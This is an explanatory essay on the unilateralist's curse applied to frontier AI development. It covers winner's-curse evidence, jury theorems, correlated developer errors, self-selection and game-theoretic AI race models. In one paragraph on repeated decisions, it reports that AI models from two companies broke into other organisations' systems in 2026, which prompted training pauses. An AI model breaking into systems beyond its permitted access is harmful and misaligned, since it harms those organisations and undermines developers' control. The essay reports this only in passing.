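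Fully rational bidders would avoid the winner's curse by bidding less than their estimates, but real people find this hard. In experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin, groups of three to five bidders usually made a profit, but groups of six or seven lost an average of $0.88 per auction, when fully rational bidders would have made $4.68. People bid more aggressively as the number of rivals rose, when they should have bid more cautiously. In laboratory auctions, managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts all the time, did no better than students.

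*Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compared several theories with data from an older auction experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman. When the winner's curse was possible, the average bid was 3.78, while standard theory predicted about 3.00. Alex Imas, who wrote a new book on the subject with Thaler, thinks bidders forget that others are probably just as smart as they are (Knowledge at Wharton, *Nobel Laureate Richard Thaler's New Take on the Classic Winner's Curse*).

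The evidence from oil leases is less clear. Thaler describes one analysis of 1,223 Gulf leases that found an average loss, and another of the same sales that found profits under different assumptions about oil prices and interest rates. Even in the second analysis, 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have made more money by bidding less. So the winner's curse probably cost oil companies money, but how much is uncertain.

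Bidders want to profit for themselves, whereas the actors in the unilateralist's curse want to benefit everyone. A company that overpays for an oil lease bears the loss itself, and can look at its accounts and bid less next time. If a nation wrongly cools the planet, the other nineteen share the loss. A bidder also has to outbid its rivals, but a unilateral actor doesn't have to beat anybody and will go ahead as long as it thinks the initiative is even slightly better than doing nothing.

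### Condorcet's jury theorem

This may seem to conflict with the idea that many judges are better than one. The best-known mathematical argument for that idea is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. If the members judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and is almost certain to be right once the group is large enough. The votes are like tosses of a coin weighted towards the right answer, because the more tosses there are, the less likely it is that most of them will come out wrong.

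The theorem and the curse are compatible because they apply to different decision rules. Take the five judges from the table, each of whom has an 84.1 percent chance of correctly rejecting an initiative worth −1. If they vote, the initiative goes ahead only when at least three of them wrongly approve it, which happens 3.1 percent of the time. If any one of the same judges can act alone, it goes ahead 57.8 percent of the time. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being wrong falls towards zero, while the chance that at least one judge wrongly acts rises towards 100 percent.

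Bostrom and colleagues call the curse the "obverse" of the jury theorem. They say the theorem concerns a group's average estimate, though strictly it concerns majority votes. The contrast holds either way, because one person's optimism can cancel another's pessimism in an average or a vote, but pessimists have no effect when the highest estimate decides.

A majority vote does block some good initiatives. Five judges would vote down an initiative worth +1 about 3.1 percent of the time, whereas if each could act alone, at least one would almost always go ahead. If missing a good initiative does as much harm as starting a bad one, letting each judge act alone leads to fewer mistakes than voting only when less than about one initiative in nineteen is bad. That condition may well hold for a community that shares harmless inventions, but it is much harder to believe that it holds for systems that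 could end humanity.

Real judges often rely on the same evidence, so their errors are not fully independent. That weakens both the jury theorem and the curse.

### Five developers judging the net risk

The net-risk judgement fits this pattern if several developers can each build a dangerous system that would harm everyone if it went wrong. In the first worked example, more powerful AI would cut the other existential risks from 10 percent to 5 percent, so the break-even AI risk was about 5.3 percent.

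Now suppose that the true added AI risk is 8 percent. Five developers agree about everything else but estimate the AI risk independently, and their invented estimates are as follows:

| Developer | Estimated AI risk | Estimated survival if anyone builds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5% | 0.907 | Build |
| B | 6.5% | 0.888 | Hold back |
| C | 8% | 0.874 | Hold back |
| D | 9.5% | 0.860 | Hold back |
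| E | 11.5% | 0.841 | Hold back |

The average and median estimates are both exactly right. Four of the five developers correctly conclude that building would make humanity less safe. Developer A believes that it would raise the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points, so A builds, and the chance falls by 2.6 points. A was not reckless by its own standards. It was off by 3.5 percentage points on a quantity that no one knows how to measure, and E was off by just as much in the other direction. E's error had no effect because E would not have built even with a correct estimate.

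These five estimates are only one possible draw. If such estimates have a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, the true risk is one standard deviation above the break-even point, as in the V* = −1 case. Each developer then has a 15.9 percent chance of wrongly deciding to build, and the chance that at least one does is 57.8 percent. The lowest of the five estimates will average about 4.9 percent, which is just low enough to justify building.

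In practice, developers also disagree about how dangerous the world would be without AI. A developer who accepts the true figure of 8 percent for AI risk will still build AI if it thinks the other risks total 20 percent and AI would cut them to 5. The decision is therefore made by the developer with the most favourable view of the whole trade-off. If developers disagree about the other risks or how much AI would reduce them, this may not be the developer with the lowest estimate of AI risk.

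Adding a sixth developer, as careful, honest and competent as the other five, would raise the chance that somebody wrongly builds from 57.8 percent to 64.5 percent. Competition may prevent the concentration of power that Altman and Brockman fear, but each new competitor is another developer that could go ahead when all the others think it is a mistake.

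## How far the model fits AI development

The 57.8 percent figure assumes that the five developers make mistakes independently. That assumption doesn't hold for real AI developers, who read the same papers, run many of the same tests and hire each other's staff. If a popular method of testing for dangerous behaviour misses something, it will probably mislead all of them.

### Shared errors

To see how much this weakens the curse, suppose each developer's error is partly its own and partly shared by all five, so that any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For an initiative with a true value of −1, the chance that at least one developer acts falls from 57.8 percent to about 41 percent. If the errors are identical, it falls to 15.9 percent, the same as for a single developer, because all five make the same decision. With twenty developers, a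 correlation of 0.5 lowers the chance from 96.8 percent to only about 65 percent.

Unfortunately, shared errors also make voting less reliable. The table gives the chance that the same harmful initiative goes ahead under different rules.

| Correlation between errors | Any one of five can act | Majority of five decides | Majority of a huge group decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 3.1% | close to 0% |
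| 0.5 | 41% | 11% | 8% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

The last column uses a formula from *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026), which splits each judge's error into a shared part and an individual part. Extra judges cancel out the individual part, but the shared part remains regardless of how many judges vote or how many votes approval requires. For example, if every developer wrongly believes that a safety method works, they will vote to approve it.

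Nobody knows how strongly developers' estimates of AI risk are correlated. Li and Hai measured the correlation for AI judges, using 174,384 votes by 28 language models on whether facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions were correct. Among downloadable models from different families, the errors had an average correlation of about 0.6. Judging a program is different from judging the risk of extinction, so this is only weak evidence that 0.5 is a reasonable guess for developers. Coxon's experience suggests that developers' views are at least not identical. He said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's understood the risks well (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

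*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) explains that groups with the same correlations between pairs of voters can have very different chances of reaching the right decision, so it matters what the voters have in common. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a large enough majority will still be right if the shared influences never make voters more likely to be wrong than right. In situations where they do so for the whole group, the majority will be wrong no matter how many people vote. The first superintelligence could easily be such a case, because every developer would be extrapolating from weaker systems.

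### Who becomes a developer

The model also takes the set of developers as given, but people decide whether to become developers partly based on what they think of the risks. Suppose that a hundred equally competent teams each consider founding an AI company, that another such company has a true value of −1, and that each team goes ahead only if its own independent estimate is positive. About 16 companies will result. If those companies then vote on whether to continue, all 16 will vote yes, even though the other 84 teams correctly judged that the idea was bad.

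Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem when they discuss who should vote on an initiative. Some people are unable to carry it out only because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed the ability. Leaving them out skews the vote towards going ahead. It also makes the unilateralist's curse look milder than it is, because an observer in this example sees only 16 developers when there were a hundred judges.

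People who work for developers select themselves too. When someone like Coxon leaves, the average opinion among those who remain becomes a little more favourable. Companies can also ignore the doubts of those who stay. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes how a company could do something that all its employees oppose by replacing anyone who dissents. A company could also keep its teams apart so that nobody has all the facts needed to recognise a 10 percent risk of extinction. A company with thousands of employees may therefore rely on the judgement of only a few.

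But many people inside these companies are clearly not optimistic about AI, as Hubinger's and Marks's replies to Coxon showed. So the companies probably attract people who think their own participation helps, rather than simply people who think AI is safe. These people may expect that someone worse would otherwise take their place. Even a founder who is more pessimistic about AI than most people can be far too optimistic about what their own company will achieve.

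Some evidence links people's work to their opinions of AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, measured how strongly they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3.2, with higher numbers meaning stronger agreement. The survey doesn't show whether people chose work that matched their beliefs or came to believe what suited their work. The best test of self-selection would compare founders with people who considered founding an AI company and decided against it.

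Interviews suggest similar worry inside the companies. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people, including seven researchers at frontier companies and four who had left one. Most of the 25 thought that using AI to automate AI research carried serious risks. The two groups of company researchers are too small to show whether those who left were more worried than those who stayed.

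### Private gain

Unlike the actors in the model, real developers can gain money, status and power, which lowers the estimate they need to proceed. A developer that gives its private gain as much weight as half a unit of benefit to the world will go ahead whenever its estimate is above −0.5, rather than above zero. If the true value is −1, this raises the chance that a single developer goes ahead from 15.9 percent to 30.9 percent. The chance that at least one of five such developers does so, if their errors are independent, rises from 57.8 percent to 84.2 percent.

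Valuing being first also raises the break-even AI risk. In the worked example it was 5.3 percent, because building AI had to leave humanity's chance of survival at 0.90 or better. A developer that values being first as much as a two-percentage-point increase in that chance will accept 0.88, which raises its personal break-even to about 7.4 percent. Developer B, which held back with an estimate of 6.5 percent, would build if it valued being first this much.

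Few people would knowingly make that trade. Private gain is more likely to bias the estimate itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that people can fail to see the risks because of confirmation bias or a desire to see their decision as "the right thing to do".

The private gains are large. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly hold shares worth $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). The founders have promised to give most of their wealth away (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). That should weaken the financial motive, though they would still have the status and power that come with running a frontier company. Commercial survival is another motive. Anthropic tells investors that it will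 lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share prospectus.

Developers have a private reason to be careful, because an AI that killed everyone would kill them too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how far this would restrain three companies competing for a commercial prize. Each company gets the full advantage of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. In the model, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent.

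Gan then removes the contest for the prize, and this alone closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk. It closes less if this step comes second, after the companies start counting all the danger they add. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent if the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

The companies in this model all face the same known danger, so none of the extra risk comes from the unilateralist's curse. Private gain would be a problem even if every company estimated the danger perfectly. But the numbers describe a hypothetical scenario, because Gan assumes how fast the companies race and then sets the strength of the contest so that they choose that speed. A real company might race because it thinks the danger is small, and this method would wrongly attribute its speed to the prize.

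### Many decisions instead of one

Bostrom and colleagues model a single decision, but developers build AI in many steps. They train a model, test it, release it and use it to help build the next one, so they have chances to notice mistakes. Nolan reports that after their models broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated. If such experience halved developers' errors, the chance of a wrong decision would fall to the 10.9 percent calculated earlier.

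On the other hand, every new step gives somebody another chance to go ahead when they shouldn't. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. If five developers face the same bad choice twice, with new and independent errors each time, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 82.2 percent, the same as for ten developers facing it once. If their errors were half as large, they would have to face the choice eight times before the chance rose above 57.8 percent, the figure for five developers facing it once with the original errors. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of repetition, since a developer who held back last year will often hold back this year for the same reasons.

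Whether learning outweighs repetition depends on when the danger comes. Gan distinguishes the danger of using a model, which builds up every month, from the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties. A pause stops the second danger but not the first, although the first decreases as safety research continues. In Gan's main scenario, three quarters of the total danger comes in the last 3 of the 18 months. If that is realistic, developers get most of their practice on fairly safe models and have very little time to correct themselves once mistakes become deadly.

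*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI could cause a catastrophe at many stages, including long after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most of what people can. People could cause a catastrophe by misusing AGI even if the companies that first built it had made no mistakes.

Dividing development into steps can also make the total risk harder to see. An 8 percent risk spread over ten equal steps is about 0.8 percent per step, far below the break-even risk of 5.3 percent. A developer who compares each step with the whole benefit of AI will approve all ten, and so take a total risk that it would have rejected as a single decision. It should instead compare the risk of each step with the extra benefit of that step.

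### When people disagree about the value itself

The curse does little harm when an initiative is clearly good, as in the earlier figures for an initiative worth +1. Someone confident that AI will benefit humanity could therefore see the freedom to build it as an advantage and the arguments over risk as ordinary disagreement.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes a broader case for acting alone. It lists people who did great good by defying those around them, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged his fellow doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. Societies already discourage such people with measures ranging from social pressure to prison, so a further rule against acting alone could do more harm than good.

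Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, but suspect that people remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures. One failure they cite is that of Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. The rabbits soon overran large parts of the country. Neither side's examples show how often acting alone turns out well, because both sides picked cases that suited their argument. Even a good average record wouldn't be very reassuring about AI, because people can't learn from a mistake that causes human extinction as they could from Austin's.

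The objection also assumes an answer to the question in dispute, whether building more powerful AI is good or bad on balance. The curse hardly matters if the answer is obvious. With a true value of −3, the chance that any of five developers goes ahead is less than 1 percent, and with +3 almost every developer would approve anyway. The curse matters when the true value is closer to zero and competent people disagree about whether to proceed. The estimates of AI risk quoted earlier run from 5 percent to about 50 percent, and the break-even in the worked example was 5.3 percent. A developer's belief that AI is clearly good is just one more estimate, so it can't show that the curse doesn't apply.

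Sometimes people disagree because they want different things. Bostrom's calculation for people already alive gave a break-even risk of about 97 percent. A developer who accepts that standard may build AI at a risk that others find appalling without misjudging any probability. The developer most willing to build still decides for everyone, but better evidence won't make the developers agree, and they no longer share a standard for judging whether AI gets built "too often".

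### Experimental tests

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports direct tests of the curse in eight experiments with 1,518 people and three supplementary studies with 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, while members of the public played games for money. In each case, any one person could impose an outcome on everyone. Participants shared a goal but had different information about whether the outcome would serve it.

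People usually imposed the outcome too often. Many did so when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. People also disliked the idea of being solely responsible for a bad result, which made them less likely to impose it. This reduced the problem when only a few people could act and knew that the stakes were high, but in most cases it wasn't enough.

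Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of the fifth experiment, shows how one of the games worked. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. Each player privately receives a clue pointing to one of the boxes, along with the chance that the clue is right. The group has to open B if at least one player chooses it, and otherwise opens A. The more players there are, the surer each should be before choosing B.

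The participants barely adjusted to the size of the group. In Baldava's approximation of the data, players in a group of three wanted to be about 76 percent sure on average before choosing B, very close to the best threshold of 75 percent. In a group of fifty they wanted to be 77 percent sure, when the best threshold was about 97 percent. If all fifty used the 77 percent threshold, somebody would wrongly choose B in about 94 percent of the rounds where the prize was in A, compared with about 6 percent if they used the 97 percent threshold. Raising the prize from one cent to a dollar raised the players' threshold by 4.4 percentage points, far less than a group of fifty needed.

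Other studies are more encouraging. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the curse applies to people who simply follow their own estimate. A more careful person would reason that their choice matters only if nobody else acts, which would suggest that the others judged the idea to be bad. The post cites a jury experiment from 2000 in which individuals responded to this kind of reasoning, and a 2003 study of federal auctions in which firms' bids were impressively rational. But those firms could practise over many auctions, and developers facing a risk of extinction can't practise in the same way.

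None of these studies tests real decisions to build frontier AI. Such a test would be very hard to run because someone would have to know the true value of building it. The experiments suggest that a few developers who understand the stakes will be more cautious than a large crowd, but how much more cautious depends on what they expect to be blamed for. Nobody would be left to blame a company whose AI killed everyone, while investors will quickly blame a chief executive who falls behind.

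## Racing because rivals seem less careful

In the unilateralist's curse, it doesn't matter who carries out the initiative. For example, sulfate particles cool the planet equally whichever nation releases them. With AI it may matter, because some developers may be more careful than others, and each can believe that it is the safest. A developer that expects somebody to build superintelligence anyway may stop asking whether building it is good, and ask instead whether it is better to build it itself than to leave it to a rival. It can answer yes even if it thinks building superintelligence is a terrible idea.

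Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers, North and South, are equally advanced. Each thinks that it would have a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe by building superintelligence, and that its rival would have a 20 percent chance. Even 10 percent is well above the 5.3 percent break-even in the first worked example, so each would rather nobody built it. But each expects the other to go ahead, and concludes that it can halve the danger by going first.

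If North and South each believe they are the safer developer, at most one of them is right. If the true risk is 15 percent for both, neither makes the world safer by going first. Developers can make this mistake without being vain. Suppose two equally safe developers each judge which of them is safer, and their errors are unbiased and independent. Each has an even chance of thinking itself the safer one, so there is a 75 percent chance that at least one of them will think so.

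Even if North is right about both figures, it could do harm by racing. Suppose competition makes both developers skip tests, which raises North's risk to 18 percent and South's to 28 percent. If North has a 60 percent chance of winning the race, the overall risk is 0.6 × 18 + 0.4 × 28, or 22 percent. The world would have been safer if North had let South build at its own pace, with a risk of 20 percent.

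The comparison also depends on how likely the rival is to build. If there is only a 30 percent chance that South goes ahead, North accepts a 6 percent risk by holding back and a 10 percent risk by building. Building is safer only if South is more than 50 percent likely to build. North also affects that likelihood, because racing makes rivals more likely to race, as *Against racing to AGI* argues.

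*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China builds one if it doesn't. If the US government considers Chinese military dominance as bad as losing control, it will build. This reasoning applies even if China is just as careful, because it counts China building a superintelligence safely as a catastrophe too. A state concerned only with its own survival may find this reasoning rational, but accepting it doesn't mean judging that building lowers the risk to humanity.

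### Why shared damage drops out of the choice

Investors usually have good reason to delay an expensive, irreversible decision under great uncertainty. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025; revised May 2026) tries to explain why the United States and China are nevertheless speeding up their AI programmes. In the paper's model, two states compete to deploy AGI, and the first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower.

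Let V be the value of the AGI if it is safe, and S the share of that value that goes to the follower. The probability that the AGI is safe is π. If it is unsafe, each state suffers damage D. The leader also pays an investment cost, I. The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines because a global catastrophe also hits the state that waited. It therefore cancels when a state compares leading with following, and leading is better whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

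For example, suppose that the winner takes everything, so S is 0, and that I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 100. Leading beats following once V is above 12.5. But the leader gains overall only if V is above 37.5, because the prize has to cover its expected damage of 20 as well as its investment. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If V is 30, the payoffs are:

| Outcome for a state | Payoff if D = 100 | Payoff if D = 200 |
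|---|---|---|
| It leads | −6 | −26 |
| It follows | −20 | −40 |
| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

Leading is 14 better than following in both columns. Each state would do best if nobody deployed, but each deploys because it expects that the other will if it doesn't. Doubling the damage widens the suicide region by raising its upper end from 37.5 to 62.5, while its lower end stays at 12.5.

A planner who cared about both states would count the damage twice. With D at 100, this planner would also wait until V reached 62.5. A state that weighs only its own losses will therefore deploy too early even without a race. A planner for all humanity would presumably wait even longer, because it would also count losses outside the two states.

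Tan assumes that safety research raises the probability that the AGI is safe, but by less each year. At a hypothetical learning rate of 0.1 per year, that probability would reach 80 percent after about 16 years and 90 percent after another seven. A state won't wait those seven years if it expects its rival to deploy in the meantime.

Nuclear deterrence works differently in Tan's analysis. A state that refrains from a first strike keeps the peace, so its payoff from waiting is zero. With the numbers above, a first strike would be worthwhile only if the prize were above 37.5, and that threshold rises with the damage. The two calculations differ only in the payoff from waiting, which in the AI case is the follower's payoff because Tan assumes that somebody will deploy.

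Tan's popular version of the argument, the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* (2026), adds that states see certain defeat as worse than a high risk of catastrophe. The formal model's result doesn't depend on this claim. In the table's example, a state loses 100 in a catastrophe and nothing in a safe defeat, yet it still races.

### Why greater fear can speed up the race

So far, both states have had the same chance of deploying safely. If a state thinks its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's, the damage D no longer cancels out, and leading becomes more attractive by D times the difference between the two probabilities of safety. Tan calls this the "saviour premium".

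North puts its own probability of safety at 90 percent and South's at 80 percent, a difference of 0.1. If the investment cost is 10 and the damage, D, is zero, North would deploy once the AGI's value, V, reached 11.1. That threshold falls to 5.6 if D is 50 and to zero if D is 100. In the last case, North would deploy an AGI worth almost nothing to stop South from deploying first. South makes the same calculation about North.

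Tan presents this as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but the mechanisms differ. In the curse, the developer most optimistic about the initiative decides for everyone, whereas in this race the developer that most fears a catastrophe may deploy first, if it trusts itself more than its rival. Tan sees this reasoning in statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk. Replacing optimistic executives with worried ones would reduce the curse but could speed up this race.

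For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would stop the race. If people learned only that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, rivals who trust each other as much as themselves would carry on as before, and those who trust themselves more would speed up. But if the accident persuaded North that its own methods were no safer than South's, North's saviour premium would disappear.

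The premium also assumes that the rival is certain to deploy if the state holds back. With North's estimates, greater damage is a reason to go first only if South is more than 50 percent likely to deploy, as in the earlier comparison. Below that, the worse North expects a catastrophe to be, the stronger its reason to wait.

### Liability and a shared prize

Tan thinks that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. One way to change the payoffs is to make only the leader pay a penalty. A regulator would require the leader to hand over a large deposit before deployment, and would keep the deposit if the leader deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. The regulator has to collect the money in advance because no one could collect it after human extinction.

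In Tan's equations, the leader loses the deposit only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe. To make the leader wait as long as the planner would, the deposit then has to be twice the cost of global ruin (2D, or 200 in the example). A deposit of 40 would be enough if the leader were certain to lose it, as the proposed rule for uncertified systems implies. Tan concedes that no company or state could put up 2D. Smaller deposits would still delay deployment somewhat, and are better suited to disasters that people survive.

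A government could impose such a rule on its own companies. It is much harder to see who could impose it on both the United States and China, and an authority strong enough to do that could presumably just forbid the deployment. Moderate penalties may also be too weak. In the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants kept choosing unsafe development even when they faced substantial private risk, although they seemed to choose it less often when that risk was very high.

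The other remedy is to share the AGI's value. If the follower received 40 percent of it in the example, neither state would want to lead until V reached 62.5, the planner's threshold. The necessary share rises towards 50 percent as the feared damage grows. At 50 percent, the leader would pay the investment cost and gain nothing over the follower, so neither would hurry. Tan suggests a windfall clause, which commits the winner in advance to share its gains, but a winner powerful enough to take everything may also be able to break that commitment.

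Monitoring would help for a while, because a state could stop racing if it knew its rival was years from being able to deploy. Tan expects the race to resume near the end, when a state that saw its rival about to win might launch an unsafe system first. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

### When restraint is in each state's interest

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also assume that a catastrophe would harm both countries equally, but they find that restraint can be stable if the harm is large enough. All three work at RAND, an American policy research organisation. In their model, each country chooses between a normal pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose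 c.

Suppose that A is 100 and B is 20. Countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to win, but one that keeps to the normal pace against an accelerating rival wins only 30 percent of the time. A country's expected payoffs are:

| What the countries do | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the normal pace | 60 | 60 |
| This country accelerates alone | 66 | 46 |
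| Only the other country accelerates | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

If the other country is accelerating, this country gains 16 by accelerating too, however large the damage from a catastrophe (c), because it faces that damage either way, as in Tan's model. If the other country is keeping to the normal pace, this country can avoid the damage by doing the same, so accelerating gains 6 if c is 10 but loses 14 if c is 30.

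At the lower value of c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each does better by accelerating, although both would prefer that neither did. Once c exceeds the advantage gained by accelerating (16 here), as it does at the higher value, they are in a coordination game. Each will then accelerate if it expects the other to, and hold back otherwise.

In the coordination game, whether a country should hold back depends on how much it trusts the other. With these payoffs, holding back is worthwhile if the chance that the other country also holds back is more than 16/c, which is 53 percent when c is 30 and 27 percent when c is 60. A country therefore needs less trust in the other when it fears more damage. Katzke and Futerman use similar reasoning to argue that inspectors enforcing a ban on superintelligence wouldn't have to be certain of catching every violation.

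Tan's suicide region has the same structure. In the earlier example with D at 100, a state would get −6 by deploying but could get 0 by waiting if its rival was never going to deploy. So mutual restraint could be stable throughout the suicide region if each state were confident enough that the other wouldn't deploy. Tan predicts a race because he compares leading only with following. That comparison is right for a state that is sure its rival will deploy, but it isn't evidence that the rival will deploy.

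*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates the chance of doom at which building alone stops being worthwhile. This threshold is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad. It doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, because a state that is confident its rival will refrain has no reason to worry about losing.

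Behaviour in the laboratory race fits a coordination game fairly well. The opponent's move in the previous round best predicted whether a player chose unsafe development. Players also took more risks when they fell behind, which suggests that a state may abandon restraint merely because it is behind. These results come from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, so they are only weak evidence about governments.

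Gan describes a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms keep racing if the shared danger is low and stop if it is high, but restraint is harder to sustain when they can hide their capabilities. Countries also have much less reason to wait if they think AGI is imminent. In a version of the RAND model with many rounds, countries receive some benefit each round until AGI arrives. Suppose that c is 10, which would normally make both race, but that a country accelerating alone loses 1 unit per round in the meantime. Restraint is then stable if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about one in seven.

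### Four strategic worlds

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a state would choose a moratorium on superintelligence purely out of self-interest. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for such a ban.

Roussel and colleagues build on a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which competing teams cut safety to improve their chance of winning and so push their rivals to do the same. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that the model includes a measure of "enmity", which compares how bad a rival's victory would be with how bad a disaster would be. At the highest enmity, losing the race is as bad as a disaster. Roussel and colleagues allow a disaster to be much worse than losing.

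In the model, winning safely has a value of 1, and C is the harm from losing control of superintelligence. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent risk of losing control, while pausing carries no such risk. The states end up in one of four "worlds", depending on C and on how far ahead one state is. The table gives figures calculated from the model's formulas for a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty.

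| World | What the states do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Equal states, C below about 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | Equal states, C between about 1.6 and 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, and each would do so even if the other raced | Equal states, C above about 8.9 |
| Subversion | The state ahead pauses and the one behind races | C between about 1.4 and 3.6, if the state ahead would win 88 percent of equal contests |

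A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If losing is only 70 percent as bad as in a winner-takes-all race, equal states reach the Trust world at a C of about 0.8 and Safe Harmony at about 5.9. Greater uncertainty about who would win also lowers both thresholds.

Safe Harmony seems to contradict Tan directly, because states in its model pause even when their rivals race. This result depends on an unusual definition of "pause", in which a state works more slowly and with perfect safety but can still win. Against an equally advanced racing rival, a pausing state wins about 18 percent of the time, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 12.3 percent. The damage from a catastrophe therefore doesn't cancel when the state compares pausing with racing.

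A state that really stopped would have no chance of winning. The risk would then be 15 percent whether it raced or paused, and no value of C, however large, would make it worthwhile to pause while its rival raced. The Trust world is more believable because it requires only that each state would rather pause if the other does.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries have founded. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 to 2025. Trump later said he had no concerns about AI extinction, which counts against this claim. In this model, one state that estimates C to be near zero is enough to prevent a mutual pause.

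### Whether the winner takes everything

In all of these models, competitors race more when the winner gains much more than the loser. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage only if it improved military power very suddenly and could defeat nuclear deterrents. If progress were gradual, rivals could keep up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and other analysts' view that spies would soon erase any lead. It adds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

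A decisive advantage would also make racing more dangerous, because a state that expected its rival to gain one could attack the rival's data centres before the system was ready, risking nuclear war. In the RAND model, the prize and the damage are independent, but Katzke and Futerman think the same features of superintelligence make both large. If so, a bigger prize doesn't necessarily make racing more rational.

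There is another reason why relative-safety reasoning works only if the winner takes everything. Going first reduces the danger from South only if North's success prevents South from building a dangerous system later. If South builds one anyway, the world faces both risks. On North's own estimates, the chance of catastrophe is then 28 percent (1 − 0.90 × 0.80), compared with 20 percent if North had stayed out.

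## Why acting alone and holding back alone are not symmetrical

A developer that stays out of a race doesn't stop its rivals from building AI, whereas a developer that builds can endanger everybody by itself. In the mathematics of the unilateralist's curse, however, acting alone and blocking alone are symmetrical. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse also arises when an outcome needs everyone's cooperation, because any one member of the group can then act as a "spoiler" and prevent it. In their example from Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld agreed to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so Baldr stayed in the underworld.

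Bostrom and colleagues' modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes presumably serve a member's national interest, but others may reflect an honest judgement about the common good. In 2011 the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would hinder peace talks. If the five members judge a good resolution independently, it fails whenever the most pessimistic of them thinks it is harmful. Bostrom and colleagues call this formally equivalent to the original curse, "with merely the sign reversed".

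The five independent judges from the earlier tables show the symmetry:

| Rule | Chance that a harmful initiative (−1) goes ahead | Chance that a good initiative (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five can start it | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| All five must agree to it | 0.01% | 42.2% |

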